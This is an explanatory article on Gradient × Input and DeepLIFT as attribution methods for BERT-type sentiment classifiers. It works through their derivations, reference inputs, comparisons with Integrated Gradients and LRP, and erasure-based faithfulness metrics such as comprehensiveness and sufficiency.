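# Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT as comparison methods for explaining language models, and why simple gradient methods are hard to beat on faithfulness benchmarks

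## Word attribution and how its faithfulness is measured

An attribution method scores how much each feature of an input contributed to one output of a model. When the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the features are words, and a high score marks a word that pushed the model towards its prediction. Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT are attribution methods from 2016 and 2017. Each needs about one backward pass through the network, a computation that training performs at every step, so few attribution methods use less compute. Researchers who propose a new attribution method for language models tend to compare it with these two, most often on BERT-type classifiers fine-tuned for sentiment.

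The evidence on Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT is mixed. They lose most comparisons with newer methods on sentiment tasks, sometimes by a factor of three or four. Under other scoring choices, they match or beat methods that need fifty times as much computation.

### From a review to a probability

For example, a model might be given the review "never dull and quite charming". A tokenizer first splits the review into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In this example, each of the five words is one token. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training (768 numbers in the standard-size BERT). A stack of transformer layers then updates each vector using the others, so the vector for "dull" can reflect the "never" before it.

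BERT is the usual model for this job. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained the model on unlabelled text, letting every layer use the words on both sides of a position. Fine-tuning it into a sentiment classifier means adding a single output layer and training a little further on labelled reviews. The output layer produces two unbounded numbers, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 1.47 for "positive" and −1.47 for "negative" give a probability of 0.95 that the review is positive.

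The steps above make up the forward pass. The backward pass applies the chain rule from a chosen output back to the embeddings. This produces the gradient, which contains one derivative for each embedding number, or 5 × 768 = 3,840 here, not counting the markers the tokenizer adds at either end. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if only that number changed slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by its embedding number, while DeepLIFT instead passes back finite differences from a neutral input. Both methods give 768 values per word, which still have to be combined into one score.

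### Scores relative to a neutral input

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the standard formal definition of attribution. For a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a neutral input x′, an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). They justify the neutral input by analogy with blame, since blaming something for an outcome means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. An attribution covers one prediction on one input, so it is narrower than an explanation in general. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that most attribution scores describe associations relative to the chosen neutral input and become causal effects only under further assumptions.

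Papers use "baseline" for both the neutral input and the older methods in a results table. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) uses the word both ways. "Comparison method" is a clearer name for an older method, and "reference input" is clearer for the neutral text. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, also uses the term "reference".

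Text has no obvious reference input like the black image used for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for every word, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Sanyal and Ren use the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding token's embedding is untrained and may lie close to that of a real word. He prefers the mask token, which replaced hidden words of every kind during BERT's pre-training.

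The main costlier rival of the two one-pass methods is Integrated Gradients (IG), from the same paper by Sundararajan and colleagues. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the real one and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

IG averages gradients along a line because the gradient at the input alone can miss the input's effect. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Along that line, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. IG multiplies this average by the distance, 2, and gives x a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

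IG scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to satisfy it too, under the name "summation-to-delta". Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zeros. IG credits the whole output of 1 to the first input, while a game theory method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could arrive credits one half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is "somewhat subjective".

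Implementations approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, which takes m forward and backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of its correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Enguehard's sentiment experiments use 50. His method, Sequential IG, uses a separate line for each word while holding the other words fixed, so a 25-word sentence takes about 25 × 50 = 1,250 backward passes. On 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT, it ran for around five days on one graphics card.

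### Faithful or merely convincing

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, so it is unclear which one to believe. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5.

Faithfulness is the property that matters, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A heat map that highlights "charming" in the invented review would look right to any reader, even if the classifier had relied on "never". Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst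 case may be one in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model.

Asking people which explanation they prefer therefore cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model. By this argument, Sanyal and Ren measured plausibility when they asked annotators to rank explanations by how well they justified a prediction.

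Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation can be strictly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong on some inputs. They propose that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is instead.

### Erasing words

The usual way to measure degrees of faithfulness is to remove words and see how the output changes. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes a single word and records the change. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, scoring each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them. One was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence that annotators had labelled negative. The correct label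 is a sensible target for finding a model's errors, but a test of faithfulness should use the class the model predicted because, on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, human labels shift the test towards measuring plausibility.

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass per word. It is an attribution method, and some researchers also use it as a yardstick for others, but it handles redundant words poorly. If a review contains both "charming" and "delightful", removing either one may change the model's output little, so both receive low scores. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares leave-one-out with LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant called S1-SHAP, which all remove words in many combinations. On 100 texts per task for a small decision model, all three beat leave-one-out on removal tests of the kind described next.

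Those tests, the erasure metrics, remove the top-scored words together. The two most common come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets on which people had marked the evidence for each label. Write p(ŷ | x) for the probability of the class ŷ that the model predicts on the full text x, and hold that class fixed throughout:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top-scored words)

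sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | the top-scored words alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the words mattered. Low sufficiency is good, because the words were enough. Either can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model grew more confident once the supposedly decisive words had gone. Sanyal and Ren add a third metric, the log-odds score, for which they overwrite the top words with padding instead of deleting them:

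log-odds score = ln [ p(ŷ | x with its top-scored words masked) / p(ŷ | x) ]

Here lower is better. Experimenters average all three over a test set.

Sanyal and Ren take the top 20% of words, which is one word in a five-word review. Suppose an attribution method ranks "charming" first, and the classifier gives the following outputs.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
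| never dull and quite charming | 0.95 |
| never dull and quite | 0.60 |
| charming | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. If masking the word has the same effect as deleting it, the log-odds score is ln(0.60/0.95) ≈ −0.46.

A second method might rank "never" first. Without that word, the classifier receives "dull and quite charming" and gives, say, 0.45; on "never" alone it gives 0.40. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.50, which is better than before, but sufficiency rises to 0.55, which is far worse. The two metrics therefore rank the methods in opposite orders, though neither contains an error. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity uses the sizes of the scores to predict how the output changes when the input is perturbed, then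 averages the squared error of the prediction.

Once the top words are chosen, comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't depend on the sizes of the attribution scores or the order among those words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes "soft" versions that blank out a share of each word's embedding in proportion to its score. Zhao and Aletras compared the metrics by counting how often a method's scores beat random scores under each one. DeepLIFT's figure was 0.561 under soft comprehensiveness, the highest of the five methods they tried. Under ordinary comprehensiveness, normalised to allow comparison between models, it was 0.372, the second lowest.

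The log-odds score is misnamed, since the odds of an event are p/(1 − p) and the formula uses plain probabilities. In the example with "charming", the true log-odds fall by about 2.54, but the score gives a fall of 0.46. The original test by Shrikumar and colleagues did measure the change in log-odds, between two classes of handwritten digit, after erasing up to 20% of an image's pixels. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* also uses true log-odds, so it can report a comprehensiveness of 4.927, even though a difference of probabilities cannot exceed 1.

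Sanyal and Ren's appendix has a sign error. It defines comprehensiveness as the probability after removal minus the probability before, which would turn 0.35 into −0.35. Their tables instead follow DeYoung and colleagues, so a drop in probability is positive and higher values are better. DeepLIFT's −0.009 for DistilBERT on IMDB therefore means that deleting the words it ranked highest made the model very slightly more confident on average.

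Researchers are also free to choose how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues either remove as many as people typically marked as evidence, or average the results of removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. They also report results for random scores, because a comprehensiveness of 0.1 could be good or poor depending on the model. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, random scores get a comprehensiveness of 0.081 and a sufficiency of 0.487. Attention weights, which determine how a network mixes information between words, get 0.105 and 0.583, so they do worse than random scores on sufficiency.

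The ERASER results also show that a more plausible method can score lower on measured faithfulness. On film reviews, attention weights agreed best with the evidence that people had marked (0.417 on a scale where 1 is perfect), followed by simple gradients (0.385) and LIME (0.280). The order was reversed on comprehensiveness, where LIME scored 0.187, simple gradients 0.142 and attention weights 0.129.

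A well-known weakness of erasure is that a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Erasure metrics are still in use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies two of them, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to large language models.

### The usual test bed, and a puzzle

Most comparisons that include Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT on text use three datasets and three models: BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. DistilBERT is a compressed copy of BERT that Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, made 40% smaller and 60% faster while keeping 97% of BERT's language understanding. RoBERTa is BERT with its pre-training redone. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that BERT was badly undertrained, so they used more data and better-tuned settings. All three models are small and old by the standards of 2026. They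 are also closely related, as Enguehard admits of his own experiments, so a result that holds on all three is less general than it looks.

The datasets are all English film reviews with positive or negative labels:

- SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues collected labels on 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences. Its test set has 1,821 sentences.
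- IMDB has much longer texts. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page lists 25,000 strongly opinionated reviews for training and as many for testing.
- Rotten Tomatoes consists of 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* traces them to Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, a paper about predicting star ratings.

Sanyal and Ren tested every combination of model and dataset. On Rotten Tomatoes, how Gradient × Input compares with integrated gradients (IG) depends on the model. On DistilBERT, Gradient × Input has a comprehensiveness of 0.068 and IG has 0.208. On BERT, Gradient × Input is slightly ahead, with 0.204 to IG's 0.203, and it also does slightly better on sufficiency and the log-odds score. DeepLIFT does worse than both methods on both models.

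Differences in computing power alone do not explain why methods that need only one backward pass are competitive on some benchmarks and lose badly on others. When Enguehard raised IG from 50 steps to 250 for BERT on SST-2, the average error in completeness fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. Occasional ties also occur outside text. Shrikumar and colleagues had earlier found that Gradient × Input and IG performed comparably on handwritten digits.

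## How Gradient × Input computes a score

Gradient × Input multiplies each embedding number by its derivative from the backward pass. For an input number xᵢ and a chosen output f, usually the logit or the probability of the predicted class, the score is

Gradient × Inputᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Potts (2022) implements Gradient × Input in a few lines of PyTorch in a notebook for a Stanford course. The last line multiplies the gradients by the inputs.

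The choice of output affects the scores. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, recommends using the value before the final softmax or sigmoid, because those functions flatten out when the model is confident. In a two-class model, the probability p depends only on the difference d between the two logits, and the chain rule gives ∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂d/∂xᵢ. At p = 0.95 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.0475, and at p = 0.999 it is about 0.001. All the scores in a confidently classified review therefore shrink by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. Using one logit alone can change the ranking, because a word that raises both logits equally gets a score even though it has no effect on the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues remove this effect in DeepLIFT by subtracting the average weight across classes,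 which for two classes means scoring half the difference between the logits.

### An estimate of setting a feature to zero

The multiplication by the input comes from a Taylor approximation. Close to x, the function f is roughly a straight line in xᵢ, with slope ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ. Following that line from xᵢ down to zero gives

f(x with xᵢ set to 0) ≈ f(x) − xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

and so

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0) ≈ xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

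The right-hand side is Gradient × Input. The same reasoning works for a whole word. The sum of its 768 products estimates how much the output would fall if we replaced the word's embedding with zeros. Other ways of combining the products lose this meaning. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) give the exact version of this quantity, which is a kind of leave-one-out. Gradient × Input estimates it for all words at once with little computation.

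The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the output is to a straight line between zero and xᵢ. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the exact change in output as xᵢ times the average derivative between zero and xᵢ. Gradient × Input replaces that average with the derivative at xᵢ.

A small invented network shows how this can go right or wrong. It uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

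h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)

f = 3h₁ + 2h₂

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden values are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 6. Only h₁ is active, so both derivatives are 3 and the scores are 6 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, which matches its score, but setting x₂ to zero activates h₂ and raises the output to 7. The true effect of x₂ is −1, so its score of 3 has the wrong sign.

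### The hidden reference input

Gradient × Input doesn't let the user choose a reference input, but the derivation above contains one. Shrikumar and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that the method implicitly measures every feature against zero. Any feature with a value of zero therefore gets a score of zero, whatever its effect on the output.

Gradient × Input can hide important features in images of handwritten digits. A "4" has a gap at the top between its two vertical strokes, and filling the gap would make it look like a "9". In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) found that plain gradients marked this gap as important. A rule equivalent to Gradient × Input gave almost no weight to anything outside the digit, because the background pixels were zero.

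The scores also depend on which input value is represented as zero. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier on pixels between 0 and 1. They built a second network for pixels between −1 and 0, adjusting the biases of the first layer (the constants it adds to its weighted sums) to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical weights, gradients and predictions, but Gradient × Input gave them different heat maps. With a different shift, they could make a pattern of checkered boxes appear in the explanation.

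They take this as a sign of unreliability. The first result is less strange, though, once we note that the reference is an all-zero input. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two heat maps compare the digit with different images. However, nobody chose the white image as a reference, and word embeddings have the same problem. Adding one fixed vector to every embedding and subtracting it again in the next layer would leave all predictions unchanged, but it would change each word's score by the dot product of that vector with the word's gradient.

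### Local and global attribution

The plain gradient and Gradient × Input can rank the same features in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of the capital C that two investments will produce in ten years:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Suppose that x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so it ranks the second first. Gradient × Input gives 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and 10 × 1,000 = $10,000, so it ranks the first investment first. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second score, but its total of $115,000 confirms the larger figure.)

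Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions. The gradient shows where an extra dollar would earn the most, while the products show where the capital came from. Ancona and colleagues call the first local attribution, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input. They call the second global attribution, which describes a feature's effect compared with a reference input. Both kinds concern a single input, so "global" does not refer to the model's behaviour in general. Bastings and Filippova prefer the terms "sensitivity" for the gradient and "saliency" for Gradient × Input and IG.

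Ancona and colleagues usually favour global attribution for explaining a prediction. A rare word might have a large gradient because replacing it would change the output a lot, even though the word contributed little. Local attribution suits tasks such as finding the smallest change that would make a model fail.

Outside linear models, Gradient × Input answers the global question using only the slope at the input. IG uses slopes along the whole path from the reference to the input, which has its own odd consequences. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The table compares the two methods at three points in the second region. The IG scores are from the paper, and the Gradient × Input scores follow from the formula.

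| Input (x₁, x₂) | IG from zero | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
| (4, 4) | 10 and 6 | 12 and 4 |

Srinivas and Fleuret find the IG scores counter-intuitive because the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points. But they are judging a global method by a local standard, since x₂ did contribute more at first on the path from zero. Still, the example shows that averaging over a path brings in slopes from inputs far from the one under study, so it doesn't simply correct the gradient's errors.

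### Where the scores are exact

In a linear model, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is aᵢ everywhere, so Gradient × Input gives xᵢ the score aᵢxᵢ. This is the amount by which the output falls when xᵢ is set to zero. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2017) describes how people who work with linear models routinely check which features have the largest product of coefficient and feature value.

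Ancona and colleagues prove that IG, DeepLIFT and single-feature removal also give aᵢxᵢ on a linear model when the reference is zero. They came close to this case with a small IMDB classifier that had an embedding layer and one hidden layer of 250 units. When they removed random groups of features, the summed scores predicted the change in the output almost perfectly for every method. Each word seems to have contributed nearly independently of its context, and on such a model an attribution method that needs more computation has no advantage.

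Gradient × Input also coincides with a method that looks quite different, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the value of the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Its basic rule, ε-LRP, divides the relevance Rⱼ of a unit j in proportion to what each input i fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

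Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, and bⱼ is the bias. Implementations add a tiny number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the proof omits ε.

The claim is that in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, every unit's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of f with respect to that activation. This holds at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for a layer of units with activations aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ), so that Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂f/∂aⱼ. Substituting this into the rule gives

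Rᵢ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × (aⱼ / zⱼ) × ∂f/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ equals the derivative, which is 1 when zⱼ is positive and 0 when it is negative. By the chain rule, the sum is ∂f/∂xᵢ, so Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The claim therefore holds for the layer below and, by the same argument, for every layer down to the input.

In the invented network, LRP passes the whole output of 6 to h₁. The inputs to h₁ are 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, which add up to 2. LRP therefore gives x₁ a relevance of 6 × 2/2 = 6 and x₂ a relevance of 6 × 1/2 = 3, the same scores as Gradient × Input. The bias receives −3.

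The proof depends on aⱼ/zⱼ equalling the derivative, which is not true of most other activation functions. The sigmoid, for example, outputs 0.5 at zero, so the ratio becomes very large for inputs near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP did not produce meaningful scores in networks with sigmoids. Transformers also contain normalisation and attention, so the equality does not hold for them.

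### What the scores do not guarantee

Gradient × Input does not satisfy completeness. In the invented network, the output is 6 at the input and 0 at the all-zeros reference, but the scores add up to 9. The bias accounts for the missing −3. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this is the general pattern in ReLU networks:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum adds up the Gradient × Input scores, and the second is the contribution of the biases. For other nonlinearities, Srinivas and Fleuret treat whatever the gradient leaves out as an "implicit bias". They found that in practical networks, implicit biases such as the running averages in batch normalisation were often much larger than the explicit ones. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses the same decomposition to represent how a network processes an input, with one column of scores per feature and a final column for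 the biases. These columns reproduce the network's output up to rounding error if dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is turned off.

Gradient × Input is complete for a ReLU network without biases, meaning that its scores sum to the network's output. Deleting the −1 from the invented network, for example, raises its output to 9, which matches the sum of the scores. Without biases, doubling the input also doubles the output, and the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to x. IG's average gradient is then the gradient at x, so IG from zero and Gradient × Input give identical scores. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, use this result to design networks that need only one backward pass for exact IG scores. They delete the bias from every layer and report a surprisingly small loss of accuracy.

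Hesse and colleagues also list which of the formal properties proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues each method satisfies. Gradient × Input gives zero to features that the function ignores, gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values, and depends only on the function, not on how the network is implemented. The two properties it lacks are completeness and the requirement that a feature get a non-zero score if it alone differs from the reference and the output changes. It usually fails the second because of saturation, as with the previous section's function that rises to 1 and then stays flat. Its scores can also jump when an input crosses a threshold. DeepLIFT addresses both saturation and these jumps.

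### Who first used the product on text

The plain gradient came before Gradient × Input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored each pixel of an image by the size of its derivative, taking the largest value across the colour channels. They also started from a linear model, but they used the size of a pixel's weight as its importance and did not multiply it by the pixel's value.

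Ancona and colleagues credit the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues with adding the multiplication, while Bastings and Filippova credit Denil and colleagues. For text, the evidence favors Denil and colleagues. In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (June 2014), Denil, Demiraj and colleagues scored sentences by multiplying each sentence's vector by the gradient for that vector. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (December 2014), Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas wrote out the calculation for single words, which appears to be the first use of the product at word level.

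The 2014 version was derived differently, by representing each word as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The embedding lookup is then a matrix multiplication, and the derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's gradient and its embedding, which is Gradient × Input summed over the embedding's dimensions. Unlike later practice, this version discards the sign and takes the gradient of the training loss that the network would incur if the opposite label were correct.

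Denil and colleagues tested the sentence scores on IMDB by keeping only the highest-scoring 20% of sentences in each review. A separate naive Bayes classifier classified 82.84% of these extracts correctly, compared with 83.04% of the full reviews and 73.20% of extracts made of randomly chosen sentences. Because this classifier was not the network being explained, the test measured how much sentiment the sentences carried, not whether the scores were faithful to the network.

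In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues presented Gradient × Input as an improvement on plain gradients for images and also applied it to DNA sequences, but they used it mainly as a comparison method for DeepLIFT. They also showed its equivalence with LRP, which Kindermans and colleagues proved briefly by induction later that year. Kindermans and colleagues also warned that multiplying by the input copies its noise into the scores. When digits contained more random noise, the LRP rule's heat maps got worse for this reason, while the plain gradient's stayed fairly stable.

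## How DeepLIFT computes a score

DeepLIFT runs the model on the input and on a reference input, then divides the difference in output among the features. Unlike Gradient × Input, which uses the slope at a single point, DeepLIFT uses the change between the two passes, so it can capture a feature's effect even where the slope is zero.

For any unit in the network, write Δ for its value on the input minus its value on the reference. The user picks the reference input, and a forward pass then fixes the reference value of every hidden unit. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions C of the features x₁, …, xₙ to an output t to add up to the full difference:

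C(x₁→t) + … + C(xₙ→t) = Δt

DeepLIFT's scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the reference, which is called the completeness property. "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" suggests choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, the paper uses an all-zero image, which matches the background. For DNA sequences, it uses either the expected frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores across the copies.

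### Multipliers and the two basic rules

To pass contributions back through many layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

If a feature lies 4 above its reference and contributes 2 to the output, its multiplier is 0.5. A derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small difference, and multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives. For inputs xᵢ, a hidden layer of units yⱼ and an output z,

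m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z)

This chain rule preserves completeness. If we multiply both sides by Δxᵢ and sum over all inputs, the terms Δxᵢ × m(xᵢ→yⱼ) on the right add up to Δyⱼ, because the contributions to each hidden unit are complete. That leaves the sum of Δyⱼ × m(yⱼ→z), which equals Δz because the contributions to z are also complete. Each operation in the network therefore needs only a local rule whose contributions add up to the change in its output, and one backward pass combines these rules.

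The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, because the bias b is the same in both passes and cancels. The multiplier of xᵢ is its weight wᵢ, and the bias receives no share of the output.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of one input, such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Since there is only one input, it gets the whole of Δy:

m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

When Δx is close to zero the division becomes unstable, so an implementation can use the derivative, which the ratio approaches.

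Completeness is also a reason to explain the logit rather than the probability. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, and the reference input is all zeros, which gives an output of 0.5. At x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output is practically 1, so x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If x₂ also rises to 100, the output barely changes, but the two features split the 0.5 and x₁'s score falls to 0.25. For the logit, x₁'s score is 100 in both cases.

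### Flat regions and thresholds

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of two inputs:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

The output rises from 0 to 1 as i₁ + i₂ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At i₁ = i₂ = 1 both derivatives are zero, so Gradient × Input gives both inputs a score of zero. Leave-one-out also scores both at zero, because either input alone keeps the output at 1.

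DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros gives a different answer. The number entering the ReLU goes from 1 on the reference to −1 on the input, a difference of −2, while h goes from 1 to 0. The Rescale multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input has a multiplier of (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Together the scores account for the output's rise of 1. (The paper places the zero derivative between y and h, but that derivative is −1. The flat step is the ReLU.)

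Their second example is a single ReLU with a bias of −10, y = ReLU(x − 10).

| x | Output | Gradient × Input | DeepLIFT from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

As x crosses 10, the output hardly changes, but the Gradient × Input score jumps from 0 to about 10. The bias term's score drops to −10 at the same point and offsets the jump, but users looking at feature scores don't see it. DeepLIFT's score grows smoothly with the output.

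Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same jump in a trained network. They generated DNA sequences of 200 letters, inserted up to three copies each of two short patterns, and trained a network to detect the patterns separately and together. Gradient × Input scores jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern to a certain degree and hardly rose for better matches, so weak matches could look far too important. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients (IG) gave scores that rose gradually. But such failures depend on the network. Because Gradient × Input and IG tied on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and threshold problems are uncommon there.

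### When inputs cancel each other

The Rescale rule can still hide an input that matters. Shrikumar and colleagues build the smaller of two numbers, min(i₁, i₂), from one ReLU:

h = ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

o = i₁ − h

With i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, the ReLU's input is 2, so its output h is also 2 and the final output is 3 − 2 = 1. With a reference of zeros, the Rescale multiplier is 2/2 = 1, so i₁ contributes 3 to h and i₂ contributes −1. Since the final output is i₁ − h, the contributions to it are 3 − 3 = 0 from i₁ and 0 − (−1) = 1 from i₂. Rescale therefore gives i₁ a score of 0, even though setting i₁ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

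The RevealCancel rule keeps the positive and negative influences on a unit apart. Call their totals Δx⁺ and Δx⁻, and let x⁰ be the reference value of the number entering the nonlinearity f. The rule measures what each total does when it arrives first and when it arrives second, and takes the average:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

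The positive influences get the multiplier Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and the negative ones Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In the example, Δx⁺ = 3 and Δx⁻ = −1, which gives

Δy⁺ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 2.5

Δy⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 3) = −0.5

The scores become 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for i₁ and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for i₂. Shrikumar and colleagues call the one-sided answer misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose IG gives the same one-sided answer, treat the choice as a matter of taste. RevealCancel would do better on an erasure test here, because removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

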